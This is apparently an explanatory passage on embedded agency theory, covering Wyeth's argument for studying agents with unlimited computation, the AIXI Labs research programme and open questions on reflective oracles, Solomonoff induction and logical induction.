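Wyeth argues for studying embedded agents with unlimited computation first. A full theory of agents with limited computation would have to describe programs that run efficiently on real machines, so it would come close to a design for superintelligence. Some current proposals can outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time. Several problems of embedded agency also seem to have little to do with computing power. For example, radiation can corrupt a robot's actions, and an agent can treat its own actions as evidence, however fast its computer is.

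Wyeth also sees a risk of building a "theory of nothing". If the universe has limited computing power, so does every agent in it. We could study what happens as that power grows without limit, but the result may depend on whether the agent's power or the environment's grows faster. He considers reflective oracles a reasonable model for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, which leaves out an agent reasoning about a more capable successor.

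Demski and Garrabrant compare the disagreement to one between a theorist and a programmer. The programmer objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model, and the theorist replies that it is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people can run. Demski and Garrabrant mostly side with the theorist, but add that what makes a model impossible to run can also make it too different from what it is meant to explain.

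Both views are right, but about different problems. Assuming unlimited computation is a harmless simplification for the problem of radiation, which remains difficult under that assumption, but a bad one for calculators and for trust in successors, because it removes the difficulty.

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that announced its plans in July 2026, uses AIXI as a model of very capable AI systems. Its founders say they would instead study efficient algorithms with proven guarantees if these existed for environments as general as AIXI's. They think this is too much to expect, because AI succeeds by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case.

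They also believe that AI agents that keep learning and pursue long-term rewards become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but say this claim needs a more rigorous basis. One commenter objected that a series of agents can converge to AIXI in theory without real systems doing so. Developers use rewards as signals to shape a system's behavior, whereas AIXI's goal is to maximize reward.

AIXI Labs lists four open questions, among others it may study:

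- How should we model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve?
- How do limits on computation and model size interact with a preference for simple hypotheses?
- How do ideal predictors turn the universal semimeasure into a probability measure?
- Are there limit-computable predictors better than Solomonoff induction?

A reflective oracle gives one answer to the third question, since it completes every hypothesis, but its choices are partly arbitrary. Logical induction is relevant to the fourth. The probabilities to which a logical inductor converges are limit-computable and dominate the universal semimeasure. The universal semimeasure does not dominate them, and one reason is that it gives probability 0 to the set of all sequences that consistently settle every question in Peano arithmetic, while the logical inductor's limiting probabilities give that set a positive probability.
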